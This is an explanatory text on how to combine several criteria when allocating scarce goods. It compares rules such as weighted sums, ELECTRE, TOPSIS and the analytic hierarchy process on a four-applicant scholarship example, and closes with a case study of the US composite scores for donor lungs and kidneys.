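If a rule ranks people by achievement first and uses need only to break ties, no amount of need can make up for a single lost point of achievement. The scales only have to show who is higher on each criterion, because the rule never compares one criterion with another. But with scores from 0 to 100, exact ties are rare, so the later criteria hardly ever matter, and a one-point lead that comes from measurement error can decide the outcome.

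Many institutions soften the rule by turning the first criterion into a pass mark. If the foundation required 60 for achievement and then ranked by need, D would fail, and C and B would win. Among applicants who pass, greater need can make up for lower achievement, because achievement above the mark no longer counts. The hard choice is then where to set the mark, since at 40, D would pass and win a scholarship along with C.

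### Letting the criteria vote

Trustees who distrust the numbers might compare applicants in pairs and prefer whichever scores higher on most of the criteria. C beats A on achievement and need, A beats D on achievement and gain, and D beats C on gain and need. These results form a cycle, so the method can rule out only B, who loses to all three.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the trouble goes far beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains how researchers have applied his theorem to criteria in place of people. With at least three candidates, no method of combining the criteria's rankings can do all of the following:

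- handle every possible combination of rankings
- always produce an overall ranking, without cycles
- put one candidate above another if every criterion does
- avoid letting a single criterion settle every comparison on which it has a strict preference
- compare two candidates using only how the criteria rank those two.

Majority voting fails the second requirement, and a lexicographic rule fails the fourth. The Borda count, which gives applicants points for their place on each criterion, fails the fifth. Suppose first place earns 4 points and last place 1. A, C and D tie at 8, and B has 6. A fifth applicant, E, then arrives with 97 for achievement, 10 for gain and 5 for need, so first place now earns 5 points. C gets 11, A and D get 10, B gets 8 and E gets 6. E comes last but breaks the tie in C's favour by finishing between C and A on achievement.

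The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to moral criteria. A voter's preferences can change, but a criterion can rank given alternatives in only one way, so a method for combining criteria doesn't have to handle every possible set of rankings. Her argument is good for a single decision but helps the foundation less, because a program has to rank new applicants every year, and their scores will form many different patterns.

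The more useful way to avoid the impossibility is to let the rule use scores, not just rankings. Rankings treat C's 5-point lead over A on achievement as equal to A's 65-point lead over C on gain. If a point means the same on both scales, the foundation can weigh one lead against the other, and a weighted sum then meets all five requirements, with the last one restated to allow scores. Amartya Sen showed that an impossibility remains unless the sizes of leads can be compared between people, or here between criteria, as well as within each one.

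A common set of grades can be enough even without a common unit. With an odd number of criteria, the foundation could rank applicants by their middle score, which is 90 for A, 85 for C, 70 for D and 64 for B. This rule also meets the restated requirements, though it ignores A's lack of need in ranking A first. It works only if the grades mean the same thing on every criterion. According to the encyclopedia entry, a close relative of Arrow's result applies if "good" for achievement is a much higher standard than "good" for need. The geometric mean avoids Arrow's result in another way, by using a true zero on each scale as the point of comparison.

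When scores are comparable, the trustees can choose among many acceptable rules for combining them. Thomas Kuhn saw a similar freedom in science. Boyer-Kassem (2026) recounts in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* Kuhn's view that scientists judging theories could weigh accuracy, simplicity, scope and other values differently and be equally rational.

### Outranking methods

ELECTRE, a family of methods that Bernard Roy began to develop in France in the 1960s, keeps the pairwise vote but takes some account of how large the differences are. In a basic version, x outranks y if

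- the criteria on which x scores at least as high as y carry enough of the total weight, and
- y does not lead x by more than a set margin, called the veto, on any criterion.

Suppose the foundation gives the criteria equal weight, requires at least 60 percent of the total weight, and sets the veto at 50 points. A veto then blocks every win in the cycle, so the cycle disappears. A leads C by 65 points on gain, D leads A by 80 on need, and C leads D by 60 on achievement. A also no longer outranks B, because B leads A by 54 on need. C and D still outrank B.

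The method therefore removes B and leaves A, C and D unranked. Strengths can offset a weakness only until the gap on that criterion is large enough to trigger a veto, so the scales only have to be good enough to judge whether a gap is too large. The method suits a shortlist, or trustees who think some candidates cannot be compared, but it doesn't decide which two of the three remaining candidates get the scholarships.

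PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in the 1980s, produces a full ranking. It converts x's lead over y on criterion i into a strength of preference Pᵢ between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted sum:

π(x, y) = w₁P₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + wₙPₙ(xₙ − yₙ)

Candidate x's final score is the average of π(x, y) − π(y, x) over every other candidate y. If strength rises steadily with the lead until it reaches 1 at 50 points, and a deficit counts as 0, then C scores 0.051, A 0.049, D −0.027 and B −0.073, so C and A win.

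The two methods treat extreme weaknesses in opposite ways. ELECTRE's veto blocks A because it trails so far on need, while PROMETHEE's cap helps A, because trailing D by 80 points counts against it no more than trailing by 50. If the foundation raised the cap to 100, every lead would count in proportion to its size, and the ranking would match the one produced by the arithmetic mean.

### Distance to an ideal

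TOPSIS, which Ching-Lai Hwang and Kwangsun Yoon published in 1981, measures how far each candidate is from two imaginary ones. The ideal has the best score in the pool on every criterion, here 100, 90 and 90, and the anti-ideal has the worst, here 40, 25 and 10. If d⁺ is the distance to the ideal and d⁻ the distance to the anti-ideal, the candidate's score is

d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻)

Each distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences, so one large shortfall adds more than several small ones with the same total. A high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another, but unevenly, and the scales need a common unit. With equal weights and no rescaling, C gets 0.596, D 0.592, B 0.579 and A 0.515. The usual version first rescales each column by the scores in the pool, which alone would change the winners from C and D to D and B.

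The winners also depend on who else applies. If A, the applicant in last place, withdraws, the ideal becomes 100, 70 and 90, and the anti-ideal becomes 40, 25 and 64. C now gets 0.584, B 0.505 and D 0.464, so D loses a scholarship to B because A withdrew. The foundation can prevent this by fixing the ideal at 100 and the anti-ideal at 0 on every criterion. D and B then win, with C close behind.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

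The trustees can choose among these rules by deciding what kind of compensation they want.

| Rule | When it fits | Winners in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A point on one criterion always makes up for the same loss on another | C and D |
| Multiplicative utility, each constant 0.2 | Outcomes are uncertain, and all the criteria reinforce one another | C and D |
| Geometric mean | Equal percentage changes matter equally, and a zero on anything should be fatal | B and D |
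| Minimum | Every criterion is indispensable, as with the parts of a safety check | B and D |
| Lexicographic, achievement first | One criterion has absolute priority | C and A |
| Choquet integral, favouring gain with need | Particular criteria reinforce or duplicate one another | D and B |
| TOPSIS, scores as they stand | Closeness to a describable ideal is the aim | C and D |
| ELECTRE, veto at 50 | A shortlist is enough, and a large weakness should block a candidate | None; A, C and D remain |
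| PROMETHEE, cap at 50 | Leads stop mattering beyond a certain size | C and A |

The foundation's stated purpose suggests a rule in which gain and need reinforce each other. D and B win scholarships under two such rules, the Choquet formula and half the achievement score plus gain × need/100. This agreement is only modest support for the result, because both formulas express the same idea and the trustees haven't yet justified the numbers in either. A plain weighted sum would be easier to explain to applicants, but it would give C a scholarship that seems better suited to B, given the foundation's purpose. The trustees should settle on a rule before they see the names, because a trustee who favours one of these four applicants could find a respectable formula that gives that person an award.

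## Setting the scales and the weights

Suppose the trustees add up the three scores, but double the need score first because they agree that need matters twice as much as achievement or gain. C gets 295, D 290, B 256 and A 205, so C and D win. If the official who assessed family finances had marked need out of 10 instead of 100, the same doubling would give A 187, C 142, B 140.8 and D 128. A, who hardly needs the money, would come first, although neither the applicants nor the trustees' opinions had changed.

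In the additive formula, a weight is the amount that one unit on a criterion adds to the total, so it means nothing until someone fixes the unit. If every criterion runs from 0 to 1, the weight is the merit added by going from the bottom of the scale to the top. "Need matters twice as much" means that going from the least need to the greatest adds twice as much merit as going from the lowest achievement to the highest. The trustees can't judge whether they agree until they know where each scale starts and ends. A need scale that ran only from comfortable to slightly short of money would deserve much less weight than one that ran from comfortable to destitute.

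### A value function for need

To turn household income into a need score, the trustees start with the ends of the scale. They decide that an income of $120,000 or more scores 0 and an income of $10,000 or less scores 100. They then find the levels in between by looking for midpoints:

- At what income would a family have lost half of what matters between $120,000 and $10,000? The trustees say $40,000, which therefore scores 50.
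- What income is halfway, in the same sense, between $40,000 and $10,000? They say $22,000, which scores 75.
- What income is halfway between $120,000 and $40,000? They say $70,000, which scores 25.

The function is linear between these points. A's annual family income of $100,000 scores 10, B's $30,000 scores 64, C's $17,000 scores 85, and D's $15,000 scores 90.

Each $1,000 of income changes the score by about two points near the bottom of the scale and by half a point near the top. The shape of a value function can decide an award before anyone discusses weights. If the trustees had drawn a straight line from $120,000 to $10,000, the need scores would have been 18 for A, 82 for B, 94 for C and 95 for D. With equal weights, B would have taken D's scholarship, because a family on $30,000 would have looked almost as badly off as one on $15,000.

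To check for difference independence, the trustees should also ask whether their midpoints depend on the rest of the file. If their midpoint is $40,000 for a student who stands to gain a lot and $60,000 for one who stands to gain little, adding the scores will misrepresent their views.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting sets weights by asking about whole ranges. The trustees imagine an applicant who scores 0 on everything, then answer three questions.

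1. If you could raise one criterion from 0 to 100, which would you choose? They choose expected gain, and give that improvement 100 points.
2. Which would you raise next, and how much is that worth compared with the 100 points for gain? They choose need and say 70.
3. How much is it worth to raise achievement from 0 to 100? They say 30.

Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for gain, 0.35 for need and 0.15 for achievement. D then scores 72.5, B 64, A 62.8 and C 57.3, so D and B win.

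The answers imply that raising gain from 0 to 70 is exactly as good as raising need from 0 to 100, and that raising need and achievement together is exactly as good as raising gain alone. A trustee who thinks either implication is wrong should change the numbers.

The points also have to change if the ranges do. Suppose the foundation decides to reject anyone who scores below 40 for achievement and rescales that criterion to run from 40 to 100. The improvement from bottom to top now covers only 60 percent of the old distance, so it should get 18 points instead of 30. If a trustee keeps it at 30 because achievement feels as important as ever, each point of achievement counts for two-thirds more than before.

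The same kind of question works for the rule that suits the foundation's purpose better, half the achievement score plus gain × need/100. The "half" means that raising achievement from 0 to 100 is worth half as much as turning a student with no need and nothing to gain into one with the most of both. If the trustees set this ratio below about 0.55, D and B win. Between about 0.55 and 0.98, D and C win. A trustee who says 0.5 and another who says 0.6 would therefore disagree about who gets the second scholarship, and few people could defend either figure to that precision. The trustees should spend their time on the choice between B and C, since D wins with either figure and A with neither.

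### Scales that move with the applicants

Many analysts avoid choosing the ends of a scale by stretching each criterion to fit the applicants they have. The lowest score in the pool becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and a score x becomes

(x − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

With equal weights, this changes the foundation's winners from C and D to C and A.

| Applicant | All four apply | A withdraws |
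|---|---|---|
| A | 0.639 | |
| B | 0.558 | 0.422 |
| C | 0.646 | 0.603 |
| D | 0.564 | 0.667 |

If A withdraws and the foundation recomputes the ranges, D also overtakes C. If there had been money for only one scholarship, C would have won it with A in the pool but lost it to D after A withdrew, even though A was not going to win. Decision analysts call this rank reversal.

It happens because removing A changes the weights. When all four apply, need runs from 10 to 90, so one point of need is worth 1/80 of the range. Without A, need runs from B's 64 to 90, so one point is worth 1/26. In terms of the original scores, the "equal" weights are 37 percent for achievement, 35 for gain and 28 for need with A in the pool, and 22, 29 and 50 without A. Need then counts for nearly twice as much, although nobody at the foundation decided that it should.

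The remedy, as with TOPSIS, is to fix both ends of each scale before looking at the applicants. The foundation can base the ends on the meaning of the measure, as with the $120,000 and $10,000 incomes, or on several years of past applications, provided that it then keeps them fixed. On the original scales from 0 to 100, A's withdrawal changes nobody else's score. The ends need an occasional review, because an applicant may fall outside them, but the foundation can review them between rounds, when no particular person gains from the change.

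### The analytic hierarchy process

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process in the 1970s, and it is now one of the most widely used ways of setting weights. People compare the criteria two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. For example, the trustees might say that gain counts twice as much as achievement, achievement twice as much as need, and gain four times as much as need.

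| | Gain | Achievement | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Achievement | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Need | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights are the principal eigenvector of this table, a list of numbers whose entries all grow by the same factor, λ, when the table multiplies it. Here the list is 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The first row gives 1 × 4/7 + 2 × 2/7 + 4 × 1/7 = 12/7, which is three times 4/7. The other two entries also triple, so λ is 3. With these weights and the original scales, A scores 80, D 64.3, B 64 and C 55, so C falls from first place under equal weights to last.

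With n criteria, λ equals n if the answers agree perfectly and is larger if they don't. Saaty measured the disagreement as (λ − n)/(n − 1) and divided it by the average value for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three criteria. The result is the consistency ratio, and he advised people to reconsider their answers if it exceeded 0.1. The ratio is zero for the table above. If the trustees had called gain and need equally important and kept their other two answers, λ would have been 3.22 and the ratio 0.19.

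A low ratio shows only that the answers are consistent with each other. The usual question, how much more important gain is than achievement, doesn't include a range, so a trustee could answer it with perfect consistency while thinking of scales the foundation doesn't use. Telling the trustees what 0 and 100 mean on each criterion before they answer largely removes the problem.

In Saaty's original version, people also compare the candidates in pairs on each criterion, and the method scales the results so that the candidates' scores add up to 1. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983 that this scaling can cause rank reversal. Their example ranks three options on three equally important criteria, then adds an exact copy of one option.

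| Option | Strength on the three criteria | Overall score | Score after a copy of Y joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 9, 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Y | 9, 1, 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Z | 1, 1, 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Y ranks above X before the copy is added and below X afterwards. On the first criterion, Y's share falls from 9/11 to 9/20, because the copy scores as high as Y. On the second criterion, where the copy scores low, X's share falls only from 9/11 to 9/12.

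Saaty and Luis Vargas replied in 1984 that such reversals can be legitimate. A shopper might prefer one hat to another until she sees that the shop is full of copies of the first. A quality may be worth less when it is common, and they thought a method should be able to reflect this. Saaty later offered versions that avoid reversals from copies by dividing each score by the best score in the pool or by grading every candidate against fixed standards.

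The reply is right about hats, but it doesn't help the foundation. A second student exactly like B gives the trustees no reason to change their minds about whether B deserves a scholarship more than A. Where rarity does matter, as with the tenth oboist, the designer should say so and score whole groups of recipients. The original method reduces the value of common strengths even when no one wants it to.

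### Asking the public

The trustees may doubt that they alone should choose the weights. Public bodies can ask citizens, as the American transplant network did when it was working out weights for allocating kidneys.

*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) surveyed 315 Mexican residents about cash payments to poor families. It used price lists, in which people choose repeatedly between paying one household and paying another as the amounts change. The point where a person switches gives the relative weight they place on the two households. Suppose someone is indifferent between 100 pesos for a family of six and 121 pesos for an otherwise identical family of four. If each extra member multiplies a family's weight by ω, then ω² × 100 = 121, so ω is 1.1 and each extra member raises the family's weight by 10 percent.

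These answers are less stable than the arithmetic suggests. In the 2021 survey, the median answer gave indigenous households about 6 percent less weight than others, a difference well within the margin of error. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 429 residents in which indigenous households got about 7 percent more. A government that had built the 2021 result into a formula would have given indigenous households less weight than others, while the 2023 result supported giving them more.

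Some people refuse to trade lives against income. The research organisation IDinsight ran a study for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that needs weights to compare saving lives with raising incomes. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that many respondents chose to save one more life however many people would otherwise have received cash. IDinsight worried about hypothetical bias, a gap between what people say in a survey and what they would do. But some respondents may have meant their answer, which would give life absolute priority, and no finite weight can represent that. GiveWell later raised the value it places on saving lives, partly because of the study, and commissioned new studies in 2025.

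### A vote on where food should go

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. Its staff chose the charities by hand, often for convenience, and 20 percent of them received 70 percent of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) invited donors, charities, volunteers and staff to design a ranking algorithm together. Of the 23 participants, 15 completed all the individual sessions.

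Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices between two imaginary charities, each described by eight facts, including driving time, local poverty, the number of people served and the weeks since the last donation. A program then found the weights that best explained the person's choices. Every question gave actual values, so nobody had to say how important driving time was in the abstract. Participants then wrote their own scoring rules. While doing so, one volunteer realised that he had favoured small charities in some answers and large ones in others, and decided that size should not count.

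Finally, participants compared the two models without knowing which was which. Ten preferred the fitted weights and five preferred their own rules. A shelter director kept his own rule, although it matched 76 percent of his answers to new questions and the fitted model matched 90 percent. He thought that policy should come from principles, and he trusted his principles more than his case-by-case answers. The study can't settle whether he was right, because matching someone's choices is a good test of a model only if those choices are better evidence of their values than what they say on reflection.

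For each donation, everyone's model ranks all the charities, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Participants also helped decide how much each group's votes count. *WeBuildAI* reports that their average answer gave 46 percent of the vote to the nonprofit's three employees, 24 percent to the charities, 19 percent to the volunteers and 11 percent to the donors.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations and found that it distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient. That is encouraging, but only the charities' employees voted on behalf of the people who eat the food. The researchers left these recipients out because the nonprofit had no contact details for them and the recipients knew little about how deliveries worked. All but one of the participants were white. The vote also produces a ranking but no common set of weights,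 so a rejected charity can't learn how many minutes of driving the group would accept to reach a poorer neighbourhood. For scholarships, where people will ask why they lost, it may be better to average the participants' weights and publish them.

### Fitted weights and equal weights

Statistics can supply weights if there is an outcome to predict, such as graduation. Other methods need no outcome. Principal component analysis, which researchers often use for wealth indices, gives the most weight to measures that rise and fall together. But two measures can move together without either being worth much.

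Equal weights need no data, and the evidence for them is better than one might expect. The psychologist Robyn Dawes called a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible, and "improper" otherwise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several kinds of linear model in five studies. The figures are correlations between predicted and actual outcomes, so 1 would be perfect.

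| What people predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
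| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time and beat regression in three of four comparisons, though two of those three used the same students. Even random weights did at least as well as the judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. Regression fell behind because it estimates its weights from limited data and partly fits the noise. Dawes advised having 15 or 20 cases for each measure before relying on regression.

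He explained the success of crude weights by a "flat maximum", meaning that moderately wrong weights produce nearly the same ranking as the best ones. Take two standardised measures, X and Y, with correlation r. The composites X + 2Y and 2X + Y then have a correlation of

(4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r)

If X and Y are uncorrelated, the two weighted scores have a correlation of 0.80, so two people whose relative weights differ by a factor of four will still largely agree about the candidates. They will agree even more if X and Y are positively correlated.

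The foundation's criteria, by contrast, are negatively correlated. Among its four applicants, the correlation is −0.29 between achievement and gain, −0.48 between achievement and need, and −0.70 between gain and need. When r is −0.8, the formula gives a correlation of zero between the two composites. The negative correlations are why C could fall from first place to last when the weights changed. Four applicants are too few to show a general pattern, but criteria are often negatively correlated within a shortlist, because it leaves out people who are weaker than someone else on everything. Those who remain tend to be strong on one criterion and weak on another.

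Equal weights also don't settle which scales to use. Dawes insisted on standardising the measures first, and called it nonsensical to add raw test scores to raw grade averages. For the foundation, equal weights put C first and D second on the original scales, and C first and A second on the stretched ones. If each score is divided by its standard deviation, as Dawes did, A comes first and C second.

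The greatest difficulty is that merit may not be a prediction of anything. Dawes considered cases where nobody can measure the outcome, such as an applicant's professional fulfilment twenty years later. He suggested adding up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation, since each probably correlates with it. This makes sense when all the measures are signs of the same thing, but need is not a sign of achievement, and no later event will show how much of one should make up for the other. Weighting need and achievement equally is still a value judgment, and the correlations in the table don't support it.

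Dawes gives an example from Denver, where the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets in 1974 and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, got the policymakers to name what mattered, which was stopping an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets without discussing policy. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers made them equal and found a bullet that the city council accepted. It was more effective than the one in use and less likely to injure, so it would have scored higher under any positive weights. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other. The equal weights determined which of those eight was selected, and the council's acceptance doesn't show that it was a good choice among them. Most of the progress came from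 deciding what a bullet should do separately from judging what each bullet does.

### Inferring weights from past allocations

In all five of his comparisons, Dawes also found that a linear model fitted to a judge's decisions predicted better than the judge. But fitting such a model to an institution's own records may not recover its weights. If the institution has often put large families first, the records alone don't show whether it cares more about them or believes that they benefit more.

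Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight developed a way to separate a household's benefit from the weight a programme gives to that benefit. Suppose a programme ranks two households equally, although the money would improve life by 3 units for the first and 2 for the second. The ranking makes sense only if the programme gives a unit for the first household two-thirds the weight of a unit for the second.

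They applied this idea to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying poor families in 1997 if they kept up school attendance and medical visits. Of the 506 villages in its evaluation, 320 chosen at random started in 1998 and the other 186 waited until 2000. By comparing them, the researchers estimated how much each kind of household gained in consumption, children's health and school attendance. They then assumed that the value of paying household i was

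w(xᵢ) × (β₁Δ₁ᵢ + β₂Δ₂ᵢ + β₃Δ₃ᵢ + a)

The Δs are the household's estimated gains on the three outcomes, the βs are the weights on those outcomes, and a is the value of paying a household regardless of the effect. The welfare weight w depends on the household's income, its size, and its head's age, education and indigenous status. A computer searched for the values of w and β that made the programme's actual ranking of households most likely, allowing for random error.

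In the working paper, Björkegren and colleagues calculated that the programme ranked indigenous households 47 percent higher than comparable households. But indigenous households gained so much more from the money that the ranking implied a welfare weight 11.7 percent lower for them. In the published study, they used a larger sample and a different method for estimating the gains, and estimated that the implied weight was about 16 percent lower (0.174 lower on a logarithmic scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.042 to 0.225 lower).

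The inferred weights are the values that would justify the ranking, whether or not anyone held them, so they do not show that Mexico's officials valued indigenous people less. The officials built the poverty score by classifying families as poor or not from their incomes, then finding household characteristics that predicted the classification. They did not use estimated gains to build the score.

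The negative sign is also fragile. The weight became positive when the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, and when they used only the line between eligible and ineligible households instead of the full ranking. In most versions, the weight remained much smaller than the raw ranking would suggest. The researchers' own summary, VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), gives the safer conclusion that the programme did not favour indigenous households beyond what their larger gains would explain.

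The method also assumes that outcomes the analyst leaves out have no value. It requires some household characteristics that affect how much a household gains but that officials had no reason to value in themselves. The researchers used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials cared about a hidden hardship that these details reveal, the method could wrongly count that concern as an interest in raising consumption.

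The method needs an experiment and thousands of ranked households, so a foundation with two awards a year can't use it on its own records. A government can use it, and can also run the calculation forwards, from proposed weights to their likely results. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that, with the weights from the 2023 survey of residents, PROGRESA would have slightly raised average consumption and slightly reduced both children's sick days and missed school days. If only the effect on schooling had counted, average absences would have fallen from 0.169 to 0.146 days a month per child, but the programme would have given priority to smaller and richer households.

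## A worked case of donor lungs and kidneys in the United States

On 9 March 2023, the United States began ranking everyone who needed donor lungs by a composite score. Kwon, Caboti-Jones and colleagues (2025) studied the effects in *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score on Lung Transplant Waitlist and Posttransplant Outcomes*. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for allocating organs, had chosen criteria, put each on a scale and given each a weight, as the foundation has to do. Within three years it voted to change both a scale and the weights. The new weights moved only five points in a hundred, but the OPTN's board approved them against the advice of its own lung committee.

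### From classes to a score

The network used to sort lung patients into ranked classes, and it still did so for kidney patients in early 2025. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) gives examples of the criteria that separate classes: whether a patient's blood type is identical to the donor's or only compatible, whether the patient is sensitized (has antibodies that would attack many donors' organs), and whether the patient is inside or outside a circle around the donor hospital.

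Such classes work much like the lexicographic rules described earlier. With a circle of 250 nautical miles, a patient 249 miles from the donor can come before a much sicker one 251 miles away. Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, explains that the new system should replace these hard boundaries with a score based on all of a patient's characteristics together, and use the same framework for every organ.

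A patient's total score varies from one donor organ to the next because it depends partly on the distance to the donor hospital. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the original maximum for each part of the score.

| Part of the lung score | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Poor prospects of surviving the next year without a transplant | 25 |
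| Post-transplant survival | Good prospects of surviving the five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Candidate biology | A blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors, up to 5 points each | 15 |
| Patient access | Being under 18 (20 points) or having donated an organ (5 points) | 25 |
| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor hospital | 10 |

Half the score resembles w₁ − w₀, the gain that the UK liver score is meant to measure, because patients earn points both for being likely to die without a transplant and for being likely to survive with one. The other half serves different purposes. Biology points help patients whom few donors match, past donors get points in recognition of their donation, and efficiency points reflect the cost and difficulty of moving an organ. One hard boundary remains, at age 18, because only patients younger than that get a further 20 points.

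### Asking people to compare kidney patients

The network planned a similar score for kidneys and began by asking people what should count. Between 27 January and 23 March 2022, 431 people took part in an analytic hierarchy process exercise that paired eight kinds of kidney patient in all 28 possible ways. The overall preferences that Larkin reports are consistent with one another and give this order:

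1. patients who can no longer have dialysis
2. patients who are extremely hard to match biologically
3. children and past living donors, with opinion split between the two
4. patients likely to get many years from the kidney
5. patients who have waited 10 to 15 years
6. liver recipients who later need a kidney
7. patients a short drive from the donor hospital.

Staff at transplant hospitals made up 65 percent of the participants, other transplant, medical or research professionals 11 percent, and patients 10 percent. Another 8 percent worked for organisations that recover organs, 6 percent worked in tissue-matching laboratories, and about 1 percent were members of the public or others. The groups' weights differed, so the plain average leaned towards the preferences of hospital staff. Larkin also calculated an average that gave all six groups the same influence. This created a different imbalance,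 because the last group had only about four people, and each would have counted roughly 65 times as much as a member of the hospital staff.

Participants compared descriptions of patients rather than abstract criteria, but the organisers still had to clarify the nearby patient's description four days after opening the exercise. They told participants to assume that the other patient was so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight. Anyone who had answered earlier might have imagined a shorter journey and given distance less weight.

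Participants' comments gave reasons for their preferences that could not be inferred from the weights. Those who favoured past living donors gave, between them, both of the grounds that Sen distinguishes. One wrote that donors had earned the right to a kidney, and another that refusing them priority might discourage others from donating.

Several people also wanted distance to count for more when the kidney was of lower quality, because a long journey could damage it. A single weight for distance can't do this, but the network can vary the weight by kidney and still add up the points, because the same weights apply to everyone competing for a given kidney. Temple describes "donor modifiers" that vary the weights this way. For the kidneys likely to fail soonest, the committee was also considering turning off the priority for children and past donors, who would usually decline them.

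### Working backwards from the results

The kidney committee used the exercise to choose initial weights. In spring 2022 it sent them for simulation to the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* describes such simulations as a standard tool. In these simulations, a computer generates patients and organs over time, lets patients' health change as they wait, and offers organs in the order that a proposed rule requires.

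The committee then changed its approach. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it wrote down the results it wanted and looked for weights that would produce them. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, argue that the analytical tools for improving allocation had advanced little since policymakers began using computer simulation in 1995. Both Larkin and Temple are among the co-authors. Temple lists the committee's objectives for ten criteria, including these:

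- Patients with blood types O and B should not lose access to kidneys.
- Sensitized patients should have the same access as others, and those who can accept almost no donor should have as much access as possible.
- The typical recipient should have waited as long as possible, so that kidneys go to people who have already waited a long time.
- Kidneys should travel as short a distance as possible, especially those of lower quality, with more flexibility for children and highly sensitized patients.

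This approach lets a committee compare the likely recipients under different weights instead of judging the weights themselves. The committee still has to decide how much extra travel to accept for a recipient who has waited longer, because the patient who has waited longest may live far from the donor. The committee selected several sets of weights for SRTR to simulate.

The project's main aim had been to move to a score with as little disruption as possible, but on 5 September 2023 the board also told the committee to reduce the number of donated kidneys that go unused, reduce allocation out of sequence, and consider faster ways to place hard-to-place kidneys. These goals depend on how hospitals respond to offers, which the existing simulator could not predict well enough. SRTR tested nine combinations of kidney-use and acceptance models against historical data. The best one reproduced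 the pattern of unused kidneys but slightly underestimated their number, and none could reliably predict how long a kidney would spend on ice.

The committee considered adding a criterion for how likely a patient and their hospital were to accept the kidney. This might have placed more kidneys, but it could have lowered a patient's priority because their hospital was cautious. Temple also describes an existing proposal for a distance scale that gives full points up to 50 nautical miles, 85 percent at 250, and 25 percent at 500, then declines slowly to zero at 5,181. The committee could discourage long journeys by making this scale steeper or giving it more weight.

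In January 2025, the committee was still developing the score, and MIT planned to resume its search for weights that spring. By November, the network had paused work on composite scores for organs other than lungs, and the board was discussing the implications for resuming it. It is unclear whether the kidney project had resumed by late 2026.

### Early results for lungs

The evidence on lungs is encouraging. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026) reviews early national and multicentre analyses and reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no worsening of short-term survival after surgery. Access seems to have improved for women, short patients and some sensitized patients. Matthew Hartwig chaired the network's lung committee in late 2025, so he had a stake in the score's success, but the review also describes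 longer journeys and more lungs allocated out of sequence.

The trade magazine OR Manager reports similar results from researchers at Columbia University, who studied 24,368 patients listed for lungs since February 2015. A smaller share died or left the waiting list after the score began, including among the most urgent patients. Because the study compares patients before and after the score began, other changes could explain some of the improvement. A transplant doctor commenting on the policy in 2026 mentioned new technology and growth in donation after circulatory death (when the donor's heart has stopped).

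Transplant rates for patients with blood type O fell at first under the composite score, according to a comment that Neeraj Sinha submitted to the network. These patients can receive lungs only from type O donors, while patients with other blood types can usually receive type O lungs as well. The old classes had given priority to patients whose blood type was identical to the donor's, which kept many type O lungs for type O patients. The composite score replaced that priority with points. Sinha claims that rates fell because the simulations had underestimated the importance of the old priority, and that they improved after the network raised type O patients' blood-type points to 5 in September 2023.

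Dennis Lyu, the lung committee's vice chair, confirmed part of this account at a meeting summarised by OPTN (2025). He pointed out that the 2023 correction had changed the scale for blood type but not the weights. Patients could already earn up to 5 points for blood type, but type O patients were not getting enough of them. Krynychka and Hartwig still found a disadvantage for type O patients after the correction.

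### Lungs that skipped the list

The composite score determines who should get an offer, but local organ procurement organizations make the offers. Sometimes they pass over patients at the top of the list and place an organ with someone lower down, which the network calls allocation out of sequence. They may do this because an organ is deteriorating and could go to waste, but the published rule then no longer determines who gets it.

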